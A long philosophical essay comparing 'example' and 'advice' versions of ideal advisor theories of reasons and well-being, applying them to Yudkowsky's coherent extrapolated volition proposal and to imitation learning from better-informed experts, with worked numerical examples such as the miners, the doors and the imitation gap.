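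Philosophers often distinguish objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, from subjective ones, which depend on the person's beliefs or evidence. A's objective obligation is to block the west shaft, and his subjective obligation is to block neither. Advice theorists can capture the subjective obligation by saying that A+ wants A to follow a *policy*, a rule for what to do given one's evidence. A's evidence is the same wherever the miners are, so no policy will always lead him to the right shaft. Always blocking east, always blocking west and tossing a coin each save five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine. An A+ choosing a policy for someone with A's evidence will therefore choose to block neither, even though A+ knows where the miners are.

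Thinking about policies also helps A+ decide how much A should try to find out. If A could learn for certain where the miners were, he would save ten rather than nine, so finding out is worth up to one life. Following a map that is right 80% of the time would save only eight on average, so it wouldn't help, but following one that is right 95% of the time would save 9.5.

A+ can want A to do something that he knows will drown a miner, odd as that may seem, because he can hope that A gets lucky without wanting him to take the gamble. Suppose a woman bets her savings on a horse at even odds and wins. Her idealized self might be very glad that she won and still not want her to make decisions this way.

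Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches a related conclusion about Railton's formula, on which a person's good is what A+ would want A to want. Shemmer argues that A+ can't want A to want something that it would be irrational for A to want, so we have to specify how A could rationally acquire the desire. What A+ can reasonably want is therefore limited by what he could reliably convey to A. A+ could want A to want to block the west shaft if he could get a message into the mine, but not otherwise.

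Limiting A+ to thinking about policies gives the right answer about the miners but the wrong one about the person who is about to drink from a glass of bleach. If the glass looks and smells like water, drinking from it is a good policy for someone with that evidence. But idealization was meant to give the result that this person has no reason to drink. If A+ thinks about single acts instead, we get the right answer about the bleach and the wrong one about the miners.

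Advice theorists probably need to appeal to A+'s desires about both single acts and policies. His desires about single acts could determine what reasons A has, and his desires about policies could determine what it is sensible for A to do. This would fit Sobel's distinction between having a reason and acting rationally.

### Whether A+ would want A dead

An advisor who gets all of this right could still have the wrong attitude toward A. Sobel raised a grim version of this worry in a 1994 article on full-information accounts of well-being, and Muehlhauser and Williamson summarize his point.

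To compare the lives that A could lead, A+ has to know what they are like. Sobel thinks that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave us unable to experience another without bias. A+ would do best to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He would then remember lives far richer than anything A will have, and he might conclude that someone as limited as A would be better off dead. People sometimes compare life after severe brain damage with the life they have now in the same way, and decide that they would rather die, even if life after the injury would be quite pleasant.

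Sobel worries that A+ might want A to die only because A's life compares badly with A+'s own, which doesn't show that A's life is bad for A. A+'s wanting A to die isn't a problem in itself, since death may be better for someone who faces nothing but agony.

Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses this as anthropomorphism, since there is no reason to assume that a sufficiently powerful judge would share this human reaction. That might be fair if A+ could be any sort of mind, but A+ is supposed to be an improved version of A. The more of A's psychology we remove, the less obvious it is that A+ still speaks for A. Muehlhauser and Williamson describe the same difficulty with Sobel's related worry that living so many lives would drive A+ insane. We can stipulate that A+ stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to A would. According to Gwern, Stephen Campbell suggests that an unappreciative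 A+ would learn to appreciate ordinary lives after experiencing enough of them. But A+ might instead become harder to please.

Railton's formula offers a possible reply, because it concerns what A+ would want if he were to find himself in A's place. This gives A+ a personal stake in A's life, so he is less likely to be indifferent to it. But it may also make the bias worse. A man who imagines waking up tomorrow with severe brain damage is putting himself in the injured person's place, and doing so inclines him to say that he would rather be dead. He thinks about everything he would lose, whereas the injured person may still enjoy everyday things such as breakfast. A+ could avoid this by imagining that he had also forgotten the richer lives. But he would still judge with those lives in mind, because he needs his actual memories to be fully informed.

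Stephen Darwall's theory suggests that A+ should care about A. Darwall holds that a person's welfare is what someone who cares for her should rationally want for her, as Chambers explains in *Welfare and Rational Care by Stephen Darwall*. People rationally want many things that don't benefit them, such as the survival of the planet long after their deaths, and may even want to sacrifice themselves. Darwall's theory has the advantage, independent of Sobel's objection, of explaining why such desires aren't part of a person's own good, and Metapsychology's *Welfare and Rational Care*, another review of his book, praises him for this. Rosati (1995) likewise notes that not everything a fully informed person would want herself to want belongs to her good. For example, giving his life for a stranger may be admirable but isn't good for A, even if A+ wants him to do it.

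Care would rule out contempt but not an honest mistake. A devoted husband may believe that his wife would be better off dead after a brain injury because he loved the person she used to be. Darwall can reply that this isn't what the husband *should rationally* want for her, but care alone doesn't explain why his desire is irrational.

Darwall's proposal also removes the need for the advisor to be a version of A, since anyone can care about A. Internalists would then lose the link between A's good and A's own motives. The proposal works much better as an account of a person's good than of their reasons. The squash player, for example, has a reason not to injure his opponent, but an advisor who cared only about the player might overlook it.

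Yudkowsky offered a more specific diagnosis in a 2013 comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post. He pointed out that people tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they are now, and to feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Experimenters can exploit this to make people's preferences circular. Any process that extracts a coherent set of wishes from a person would have to remove such inconsistencies anyway. Yudkowsky thinks A+ would then stop seeing A's life as a huge loss, so Sobel's problem probably wouldn't arise.

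Some invented numbers help test this. Say that A's life is worth 20, A+'s life is worth 100, and death is worth 0. Suppose that A+ doubles losses. From his own level of 100, A's life is a loss of 80, which he feels as −160. But death is a loss of 100, which he feels as −200, so he should still want A to live. He prefers A's death only if he treats A's life as a loss and death as neutral:

| How A+ judges | A's life | A's death | What A+ prefers |
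|---|---|---|---|
| Both by what they are worth | 20 | 0 | life |
| Both as losses from his own level | −160 | −200 | life |
| Life as a loss, death as neutral | −160 | 0 | death |

So a tendency to exaggerate losses doesn't by itself explain why A+ would want A dead. A+ must also leave death out of the comparison. People plausibly do this, since they often think of death as an escape and forget that it is also a loss. Leaving death out is inconsistent, so Yudkowsky's procedure would correct the bias that Sobel describes, even though Yudkowsky's diagnosis of it is incomplete.

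It doesn't work if A+'s values have changed. Suppose A's greatest pleasure is playing cards with his friends, and A+ has come to think that only great music and mathematics make life worth living. A+ might then think A's life is worth less than nothing, even without comparing it with his own. Yudkowsky would also give A+ an accurate model of A, so that A+ knew how much A enjoyed his card games and didn't expect A to react as A+ would. A+ needs this knowledge, but he could have it and still consider the enjoyment worthless. Tubert's restriction, that A+ must take A's basic concerns as given, solves this problem. A+ then has to judge A's life by what matters to A, so the card games count in its favour.

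Muehlhauser and Williamson also consider letting several extrapolated versions of a person vote and bargain with one another, but they doubt that this would answer Sobel's objection. If all the voters have lived far better lives than A, they may share a bias that voting won't remove.

### Why A should listen to A+

Rosati asks why A+'s desires should have any authority over A, whereas Johnson asks whether they could motivate him. Even if A+ is kind and consistent, he may have changed so much that A has little reason to treat his wishes as a guide.

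Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes her friends feel, her idealized self has to empathize with them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what this empathetic self wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and so needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want it.

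Rosati also doubts that one advisor could fully appreciate very different lives. Unlike choosing between peach and licorice ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity changes a person's tastes, because a person has to develop certain sensibilities for one and suppress them for the other. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that he would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin objects that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. This seems right, but Rosati's question about authority doesn't depend on his being impossible.

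Her answer, in a 1996 article, is that A's own standards have to endorse the idealization. She asks what A would care about in "ordinary optimal conditions", when he is calm, thinking clearly and aware of the information available to him. Something can be good for A only if it meets two conditions:

1. A+ would care about it for A.
2. A, in ordinary optimal conditions, would care about what A+ wants for him.

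In the bleach case, any calm person would want an advisor who knew what was in the glass, so A+'s wishes have authority. The squash player, once he had cooled down, would presumably be happy to take guidance from a version of himself without the rage. The blunt woman's case is less clear. Her empathetic self can speak for her if, in a reflective moment, she suspects that she is missing something about other people, but not if she is content with her bluntness.

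Rosati's second condition offers another answer to Sobel. Suppose A learned that his idealized self wanted him dead because ordinary life had come to seem so drab to that self. A could reasonably say that this self had lost touch with A's life, and refuse to be guided by him. A+ wouldn't have to be free of bias as long as A could reject a biased A+. But A may not know enough to recognize the bias. He might also defer to A+ even here, if he thought of him as an enlightened sage. In that case, Rosati's second condition wouldn't protect him, and we would still have to correct A+'s judgment as Yudkowsky suggests.

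The proposal also helps explain why we should idealize at all. David Enoch, in a passage that Gwern quotes, compares idealization to checking a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if A's desires make things good for him, there seems to be no reason to correct them. Railton can reply that A+ is only an instrument for detecting A's interests. Philosophers who think that A's idealized desires determine his good need another answer, and Rosati's is that we should correct A's desires in the ways that A himself, on reflection, would want.

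People differ about which corrections they want in their idealized selves. *On the limits of idealized values* lists some that philosophers have proposed, including more information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, greater willpower, more empathy, and the removal of attitudes that a person doesn't endorse. A monk might want his idealized self to be completely dispassionate, while a poet might think such a self would understand nothing about him. On Rosati's proposal, the monk and the poet should have different advisors.

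Rosati also thinks that full-information accounts go wrong about people's ideals, because they identify people with the motives they currently have. A timid man may want to become someone who speaks his mind, although almost everything he wants from day to day is to avoid trouble. If A+ works only from the man's current motives, he may want the man to stay quiet. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a personal ideal can itself be one of those motives. This is a good reply if A+ gives the ideal proper weight. But the man may regard his wish to be braver as the better guide to what kind of person to be, even if it is much weaker than his wish for a quiet life. A+ would need to know which desires the man identifies with, as well as how strong they are.

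Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for the view that a person's good has to connect with what they care about, and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, the blunt woman might be better off with more empathy even if she would never care about having it. Loeb (1995) thinks that full-information theories face a trade-off. We want to say that informed desires are an improvement on uninformed ones, and Railton's theory explains this better than Brandt's. But Loeb argues that it does so only by idealizing in a way that undermines Railton's internalism.

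An A+ who knew less would be easier to recognize as a version of A. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, and suggests that Rosati might accept an account that required the person to know only as much as she could. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* similarly distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and defends theories based on informed preferences.

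If A+ knew only what A could find out, he would no longer know which shaft the miners were in, so he would want A to block neither. He also wouldn't remember any lives so good that A's seemed worthless. But he might not know about the bleach, if A couldn't discover it before drinking. Rosati's condition allows A+ to have some of this knowledge without the rest, because almost anyone, thinking calmly, would want an advisor who knew what was in the glass, even if they didn't want advice from someone who had lived a thousand better lives.

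## Which model coherent extrapolated volition adopts

Philosophers use an idealized self to explain what reasons people have, or what is good for them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using one to set the goal of an AI powerful enough to determine the future of humankind. He didn't trust anyone, including himself, to write that goal directly, so he proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they were wiser, and act on that.

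On balance, CEV is closer to the advice model, although Yudkowsky wasn't writing about Smith's distinction and some of his wording fits each model. CEV differs from Smith's version of the advice model because the idealized self's wish is about what an AI does rather than what the actual person does.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky begins by distinguishing a person's decision from their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

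Yudkowsky offers four explanations of why handing over box A wouldn't help Fred:

1. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it.
2. He would look back and wish he had chosen the other box.
3. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for box A only because he thought it was that box.
4. He would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

Only the fourth imagines a better-informed Fred. The first two predict how the actual Fred would feel about what he got.

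The example and advice models agree about this case. Fred+ is Fred with the one fact he lacks. Fred+ would take box B, and he would also want Fred to have it. As with the glass of bleach, the two men differ only in one piece of information, and the diamond is worth the same to both.

The models diverge if we change the story slightly, so that box B also contains a scorpion and box A contains a pearl. Fred+ knows about the scorpion and would tip the box out carefully, so he would still take box B for himself. But Fred would reach straight in. If Fred's only options are to do that or to take box A, Fred+ may well want him to have the pearl. To tell which model CEV adopts, we need passages where the improved person differs from the actual one in a way that affects what the actual one should get.

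Yudkowsky then asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. This is a much harder question for Fred, who turns out to be a hunter-gatherer from an island where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education to answer it, and today's Fred might not recognize the man he would become. But his present wishes still bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips.

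### How CEV is supposed to work

The AI first builds a model of each person's mind, in as much detail as it needs. It then estimates what that person would want after certain changes. In principle, Yudkowsky says, it is estimating what would happen if someone altered the actual mind by adding knowledge, letting it think for a year, or watching its opinions develop over fifty years. He describes four kinds of change:

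- People would know more, as Fred does when he learns where the diamond is.
- They would think faster and better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler plan after another week's thought.
- They would be more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
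- They would have "grown up farther together", so that their views developed through contact with other people and not in a padded cell.

Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that extrapolating a person in this way isn't quite the same as idealizing them. An idealized self can have perfect knowledge regardless of how it got it, while an extrapolated self is someone the actual person would become through a particular process, and needn't be perfect. CEV therefore involves many possible versions of A+, some much more like A than others.

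Yudkowsky calls this difference *distance*, and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a lot of education and argument before they agreed. At a long distance, they would find the volition incomprehensible. He also wants the AI to track *spread*, which is uncertainty about what the person would want, and *muddle*, which is inconsistency. For example, a person is muddled if they wouldn't want a banana once they had one but would complain if they didn't get one.

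The AI then looks for agreement between people, giving more weight to strong and consistent wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60%. If the strong preference has a strength of 8 and the weak one a strength of 1, the totals are 80 and 60. Where people's wishes don't agree, the AI should leave the matter open. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the proposal, nearly everyone might want the AI to stop machines from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machines and leave the toppings alone.

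Yudkowsky intends CEV to be only a first step. He calls it an "initial dynamic", an extrapolating procedure for finding out what people would want to run in its place. They might want a better way of extrapolating their wishes, a legislature, or something that doesn't extrapolate anything. If they wouldn't want a machine to act on their extrapolated wishes at all, CEV should replace itself or shut down. He starts from everyone's wishes together, instead of giving each person their own AI, because a collective procedure could later be replaced by individual ones, and he thinks the reverse would be impossible.

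### Passages that fit the example model

When Yudkowsky explains what it means to say that Fred wants box B, he imagines an alternate Fred who knows where the diamond is and *chooses* box B. This follows the example model, in which we put an improved person in Fred's place and treat what he does as the answer for Fred. But the two models give the same answer about the boxes, so we can't tell from the passage what Yudkowsky would do about the scorpion.

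Yudkowsky's remarks about his own values are better evidence. He says he can't state exactly what he should care about. He can only take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were and had grown up farther with everyone else, and "call it the right answer". The improved Yudkowsky gives his own considered view, and the actual Yudkowsky accepts it as correct for himself. If the improved one came to care only about mathematics, apparently the actual one should too, even if he had no talent for it.

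An advice theorist could reply that the question is what the *actual* Yudkowsky should care about. His improved self could answer, "You should care about your friends, although I have moved on to mathematics." The passage allows this reading, but it isn't the most natural one. The difference wouldn't matter if the right answer were the same for everyone, but Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single grand theory of what to care about.

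He also often describes volition as a kind of decision. CEV is supposed to estimate what humankind would *decide* if it knew more, and what most people would decide once they were wise enough. In the 2013 discussion of Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, he describes a simple method in which the AI separates a person's values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the decision again. Someone who was about to drink bleach would then decide not to.

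Giving a model of someone's decisions the AI's beliefs is more or less the example model turned into a computation. It has the same weakness, since a cinema-goer with the AI's beliefs would already know the film times and wouldn't look them up, even though the actual cinema-goer has reason to. Yudkowsky adds that getting coherent advice from a realistic model of someone's decisions would take more than this change of beliefs.

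### Passages that fit the advice model

One question Yudkowsky has the AI answer is "What Friendly AI does Fred's extrapolated volition want?" By a Friendly AI he means one that has a good goal and keeps to it. The question is about what Fred+ wants to exist in Fred's world. Under the example model, we would instead ask what Fred+ would do, and a Fred+ who had learned to program might write the code. It would be absurd to conclude that Fred should do the same, since he has never seen a computer. Yudkowsky does imagine a Fred who could specify the code, but only as a way of learning what the AI should be like.

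The murder case also involves an attitude towards the actual person, since the improved Fred is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky says we may not want a machine to do things in our name that our future selves will regret. This is only weak evidence for the advice model, because the improved Fred presumably wouldn't kill Steve either.

Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that we can understand. He doesn't think this would be a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake. But it probably would be a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He wants the AI to listen closely when our distant selves warn that we will regret something, but to be much slower to act on their positive demands.

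On the example model, if A+ would devote himself to cheesecake in A's place, then A has a reason to do so too. Yudkowsky clearly rejects this. This doesn't show that he accepts a simple advice model, because he would also be cautious if the distant selves wanted *us* to eat cheesecake. He would be cautious because the prediction is uncertain and we can't understand why they would want it. The passage is therefore better evidence against the example model than for the advice model. The warning does sound like advice, since it concerns what present people are about to do and how they will feel about it later.

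It makes sense to treat warnings and demands differently. If the prediction about cheesecake is wrong, a ban on destroying it will have done very little harm, but a life organized around eating it will have been wasted. Yudkowsky argues more generally that ruling out a narrow range of futures should require less agreement than steering everyone into one.

However, he had changed his mind about these rules by the time he published them. He worried that if the initial dynamic had to make compromises, people might never agree enough to replace it with something better. So he came to regard the rules as suggestions for a society that people might later choose, and thought the rules belonged in the first step only if they didn't get in the way. The cheesecake passage still shows how he thought about distant selves, but it isn't a fixed part of CEV.

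Arbital's later definition is more explicit. Under it, a superintelligence based on CEV would do roughly what existing people "would want* the AI to do" if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The asterisk marks what people would want after extrapolation. In Arbital's example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want you to if they knew. The better-informed friend has a wish about what someone else does for the actual friend.

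The models agree about the lemonade, but they can disagree about another of Arbital's cases. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion is to work out what they would ask us to do for them if they learned that their preferences were circular. They might then settle on pineapple for themselves, but remember how much they used to enjoy choosing and ask us to let their earlier self pick the toppings. If the answer depends too much on how we explain the problem, Arbital recommends something simpler, such as seeing what they choose when offered all three.

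The strongest evidence for the advice model is Yudkowsky's 2013 comment on the objection that the idealized self, A+, might want the original person, A, dead. In it, he gives the extrapolated volition an accurate model of the original person. Someone choosing only for himself would have no use for this model. Unless Fred+ is deciding what Fred should get, he doesn't need to know that Fred will reach into the box without looking. Yudkowsky describes this knowledge of the original person as basic to the whole idea of volition and connects it with ideal advisors.

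In the same comment, he says that a version of him addicted to heroin would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want the AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. His extrapolated self should know how strong the craving would be without being moved by it, much as the squash player's advisor knows about the player's rage without feeling it.

Yudkowsky wrote this nine years after the original proposal, in reply to a post that compared CEV with ideal advisor theories, so it can't prove what he had in mind in 2004. But it fits his earlier question about which AI Fred's volition wants, and it is the only one of these passages where he says directly how the improved person should take account of the actual one.

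### A wish about what a machine does

These passages support the advice reading overall. Yudkowsky mostly uses the language of the example model when he explains how to discover an improved person's opinions, or when copying that person would do no harm. When the improved person has strange tastes, or an altered person has dangerous ones, he doesn't think the actual person should simply inherit them. His remark about the right answer is the main exception. It suggests he might accept something closer to the example model for a person's deepest values.

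Even so, CEV differs from the advice model as Smith states it. If we consider a single person and set aside the search for agreement, its rule would be that the AI should φ if and only if A+ would want the AI to φ, given what A and his circumstances are like.

In CEV, A may not have to do anything, which changes what A+ can sensibly want. An advisor who cares about what A can reliably do won't want the cinema-goer to leave at exactly the right time by luck, but can want an AI to do many things A could never do. In the scorpion case, Fred+ no longer has to settle for the pearl, because he can want the AI to remove the scorpion.

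CEV also involves no advice in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies instead of consulting their extrapolated selves. He wants a CEV that will "shut up and help". He says CEV would have no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it.

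This fits the view that what matters is what A+ wants for A, not what A+ would tell him. But it has little to do with Smith's interest in how reasons guide people. On Smith's account, A+'s wishes move A through A's beliefs about them. Yudkowsky would rather the AI didn't supply those beliefs, and he doesn't claim that Fred has a reason to do whatever Fred+ wants. Someone could accept CEV as a goal for an AI and still hold the example model of reasons or be an externalist about them.

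Yudkowsky suspects that people would want CEV to provide something like emergency first aid, so in searching for agreement it would look for measures that are good enough across a wide range of possible extrapolations. He warns that the result may not match any individual's best decision. Fred therefore can't assume that his own improved self wanted what the AI does.

The conclusion that CEV adopts the advice model also applies only to its first step. If people's extrapolated selves wanted a successor AI that imitated ideal human beings, CEV would build one. The advice model would then explain why the successor followed the example model.

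### What the actual person decides

Yudkowsky tries to give the actual Fred a say, even if the AI acts on the wishes of Fred+, by requiring the AI to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out which AI Fred's volition wants, the AI has to ask, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" For example, if Fred hates Steve but doesn't think that anyone should kill out of hatred, the AI can leave the hatred out because Fred would want it left out, not because the programmers disapprove of it.

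This resembles Rosati's condition that the actual person, when calm and thinking clearly, would care about what A+ wants for him. Under both, A+ has authority only if the actual person's own standards support it. But Rosati specifies which version of the person must agree, and it is less clear which Fred the AI should consult. Today's Fred may have foolish views about which of his desires should count, and a much wiser Fred may no longer share today's Fred's standards.

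Asking what someone would mean by "wisdom" if they were wiser would be circular, so Yudkowsky proceeds in stages. We can ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting person, keeping track of the distance at each stage. The process has to start from "the foothills of your current self".

This gives the actual person influence over the extrapolated self. A man who wishes he were kinder and a man who wishes he were more ruthless might have very different extrapolated selves, even if they have much the same desires now. Yudkowsky suspects that most people would like to be better than they are, but admits he has no good evidence for this.

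The influence is also indirect. The AI predicts which desires Fred would include, and Fred may never hear about it. The AI gives some weight to his present decisions, but his future self's horror can outweigh them. Yudkowsky wouldn't allow one human being to treat another this way. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's own good.

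He expects the actual person's influence to grow. As people become wiser and better informed, their decisions should come closer to their volitions, until they can vote on what happens. He regards this as a natural result of the procedure, not an extra rule. Extrapolation corrects for the gap between what people decide and what they would decide if they were wiser, so it has less to correct as the gap closes.

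The example and advice models converge for the same reason. If Fred already knows where the diamond is and how to avoid the scorpion, then Fred+ would do what Fred does and would want him to do it. The models also converge in the squash player's case as his chance of lashing out falls towards zero.

But someone can decide exactly as A+ would want without being much like A+. The squash player does this if he recognizes his bad temper and walks away. His decision matches his volition on the advice reading, although his idealized self would still have crossed the court. The models converge only if people's decisions improve because the people themselves have changed, not just because they have learned to manage their failings. Yudkowsky seems to mean the first kind of improvement, since he describes people who know enough and are smart, experienced and wise enough to vote directly.

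### Finding out what is good and defining it

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that CEV and ideal advisor theories serve different purposes. An ideal advisor theory is an account of what it is for something to be good for a person, so a single clear counterexample can refute it. CEV is a method an AI could use to find out what is good for people, and it can be useful without being perfect, just as a thermometer that reads half a degree too high is still useful.

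Tarleton (2010) describes CEV similarly in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper with the same main title as Yudkowsky's. On this description, programmers shouldn't try to build any particular moral theory into an AI. They should build a system to "discover what goals we would, upon reflection, want". Such a system would directly discover what people would want, and we would need a further claim to conclude that those goals are good.

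Railton claims that an improved person's wishes are a reliable sign of what is good for the actual person. Another view is that being good or right just consists in being what the improved person would want. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* takes the second view, holding that when we ask what is right, we are asking about the result of extrapolating our own ways of making decisions. On this theory, extrapolated volition defines what is right, so Muehlhauser and Williamson's contrast applies to CEV as a procedure for an AI but not to the accompanying moral theory.

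The two fit together if we distinguish the result of a perfect extrapolation from an AI's estimate of it. Arbital compares this with a superintelligence estimating how many grains of sand you would count on a beach if you had unlimited time and attention. You would learn something true about the beach from that estimate, but neither your brain nor the superintelligence would have made it true. Similarly, an AI might tell you that after enough thought you wouldn't want to eat cows. On this theory, you would have learned something about whether eating them is right, although the AI could have extrapolated incorrectly.

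The theory also has to explain why changing people's desires doesn't change what is right. Arbital's answer is that "right" refers to the result of extrapolating your mind as it actually is now. Suppose a pill would make you want to murder children. If right and wrong depended on extrapolating whatever mind you had at the time, taking the pill might seem to make murder acceptable. On Arbital's account, what you now call wrong would still be wrong after the pill changed what you want.

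Arbital calls the theory "externalist", meaning that a moral truth needn't motivate every possible mind. A machine that cares only about making paperclips isn't making a mistake when moral arguments don't motivate it. Internalists about reasons, such as Williams, can agree. They would say that the machine has no reason to stop, because nothing it cares about would lead it to. The theory ties what is right to the minds of the people asking the question, so in this respect it is closer to internalism than its label suggests. Arbital lists the ideal advisor theories of Railton and John Harsanyi among its closest predecessors.

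If CEV is only a method of finding out what reasons people have, some of the objections to the example model matter less. An AI that overlooked people's reasons to walk in on their own surprise parties could still be very useful. But a method also needs to avoid large and regular errors, and the example model goes wrong whenever people need information that their idealized selves already have, or have weaknesses that their idealized selves don't. These cases are so common that an AI relying on the model would misjudge almost everyone several times a day.

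## Machines that copy an ideal person and machines that serve an actual one

A similar choice arises when developers train an AI on the judgment of someone who knows more than it does. They can train it to do what that person would do in its place, or what that person would want it to do, given what it can observe and do. The first resembles the example model and the second resembles the advice model, with the AI as the actual self and the better-informed person as A+.

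The parallel is structural. The same difficulty arises because the best action for someone with full information can be a bad one for anybody who lacks it. This is so even though the better-informed person isn't an idealized version of the AI, and it doesn't require the AI to have normative reasons.

### Learning from an expert who sees more

In imitation learning, a program learns to reproduce an expert's behaviour. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, developers record what the expert does in many situations. The program learns to predict what the expert would do in a given situation, and then does it. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that imitation is more widespread than it sounds, since translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy the people who label the pictures.

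Experts make mistakes, and *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a program which ignores this possibility will learn the mistakes too. A less obvious problem is that the expert may have information the program lacks. Lecture slides from Stanford give the example of a chatbot that learns from real conversations, in which one friend asks another about last weekend's basketball game. The chatbot has no way to tell whether there was a game. The slides recommend giving the program more context, or giving the expert only the information that the program will have.

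An invented example shows how much harm the expert's extra knowledge can do. One of three doors hides a prize worth 1, and opening either of the others loses 1. The prize moves at random between rounds. A fourth door opens slowly but always earns 0.5 after allowing for the wait. The expert can see where the prize is, so she earns 1 every time, but the learner can't see behind any of the doors.

In the recordings, the expert opens each of the first three doors a third of the time and never opens the fourth. The doors look the same to the learner in every round, so its best prediction gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. If it acts on this prediction, its average payoff is

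1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3.

It could earn 0.5 by always opening the slow door.

More recordings wouldn't help. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the learner assigned to the expert's choice. Assigning 1/3 to each of the first three doors gives an error of log 3, or about 1.10. Spreading the probability evenly over all four doors raises it to log 4, or about 1.39. Always opening the slow door is the learner's best policy, but it makes the error infinite because the expert never opens that door.

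An expert who wanted the learner to do well with the information it has would want it to open the slow door, just as an advisor choosing a policy for the miners' rescuer would have him block neither shaft. But the expert would never open the slow door herself, so the learner can't learn this by watching her.

A clue about the prize helps the imitator, but less than it could. Suppose a light marks the right door 90% of the time and is equally likely to mark either of the others when it is wrong. Always following the light earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An imitator matches the expert's frequencies, so it picks the marked door 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. It finds the prize in only 81.5% of rounds and earns 0.63.

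A learner could instead copy the expert's goal. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) contrasts learning how an expert does something with learning why, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. A learner that knew the expert wanted the payoffs could find its own way to get them. However, the recordings show only that the slow door pays less than the winning door. It might pay 0.5 or −5, and an expert who can always see the prize doesn't need to know which.

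### Experiments on the imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one that the student learns from it the *imitation gap*. They prove that a perfect imitator averages the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student. If S is the full situation and f(S) is what the student sees of it, then on seeing o the student's policy is

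π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o].

In the door example, averaging the expert's three choices gives 1/3 for each door.

Another of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. A student that can see only a short distance should pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn round if the goal isn't there. But the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so a student that imitates the teacher steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 10 steps away and the student can see 1 step ahead, the teacher needs 10 steps and a sensible student needs 19 on average. The imitator needs 91 on average, including 81 just to see an end.

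Weihs and colleagues compared fifteen training methods on thirteen tasks. In one task, Poisoned Doors, one door has a combination lock and gives a reward of 1 if the student enters the right code, which never changes. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, but only the teacher knows which door gives 2. With N doors, a student that imitates the teacher gets an average reward of −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which is −2/3 when there are four doors.

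Their own method, ADVISOR, mixes imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A second predictor guesses the teacher's action from only what the student sees. Where it guesses well, the student mostly imitates, and elsewhere the student mostly learns from rewards. Imitation gets the weight w = e^(−αd), where d measures how far the guess is from the teacher's choice and α is a constant, and rewards get the weight 1 − w. In the three-door example, d is log 3, so if α is 4, imitation gets a weight of only 1/81, and the student learns almost entirely from rewards and can discover the slow door.

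| Task | Rewards only | Imitation only | Other mixtures of the two | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors, average reward | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Reaching a given point, success rate | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Finding a kind of object, success rate | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

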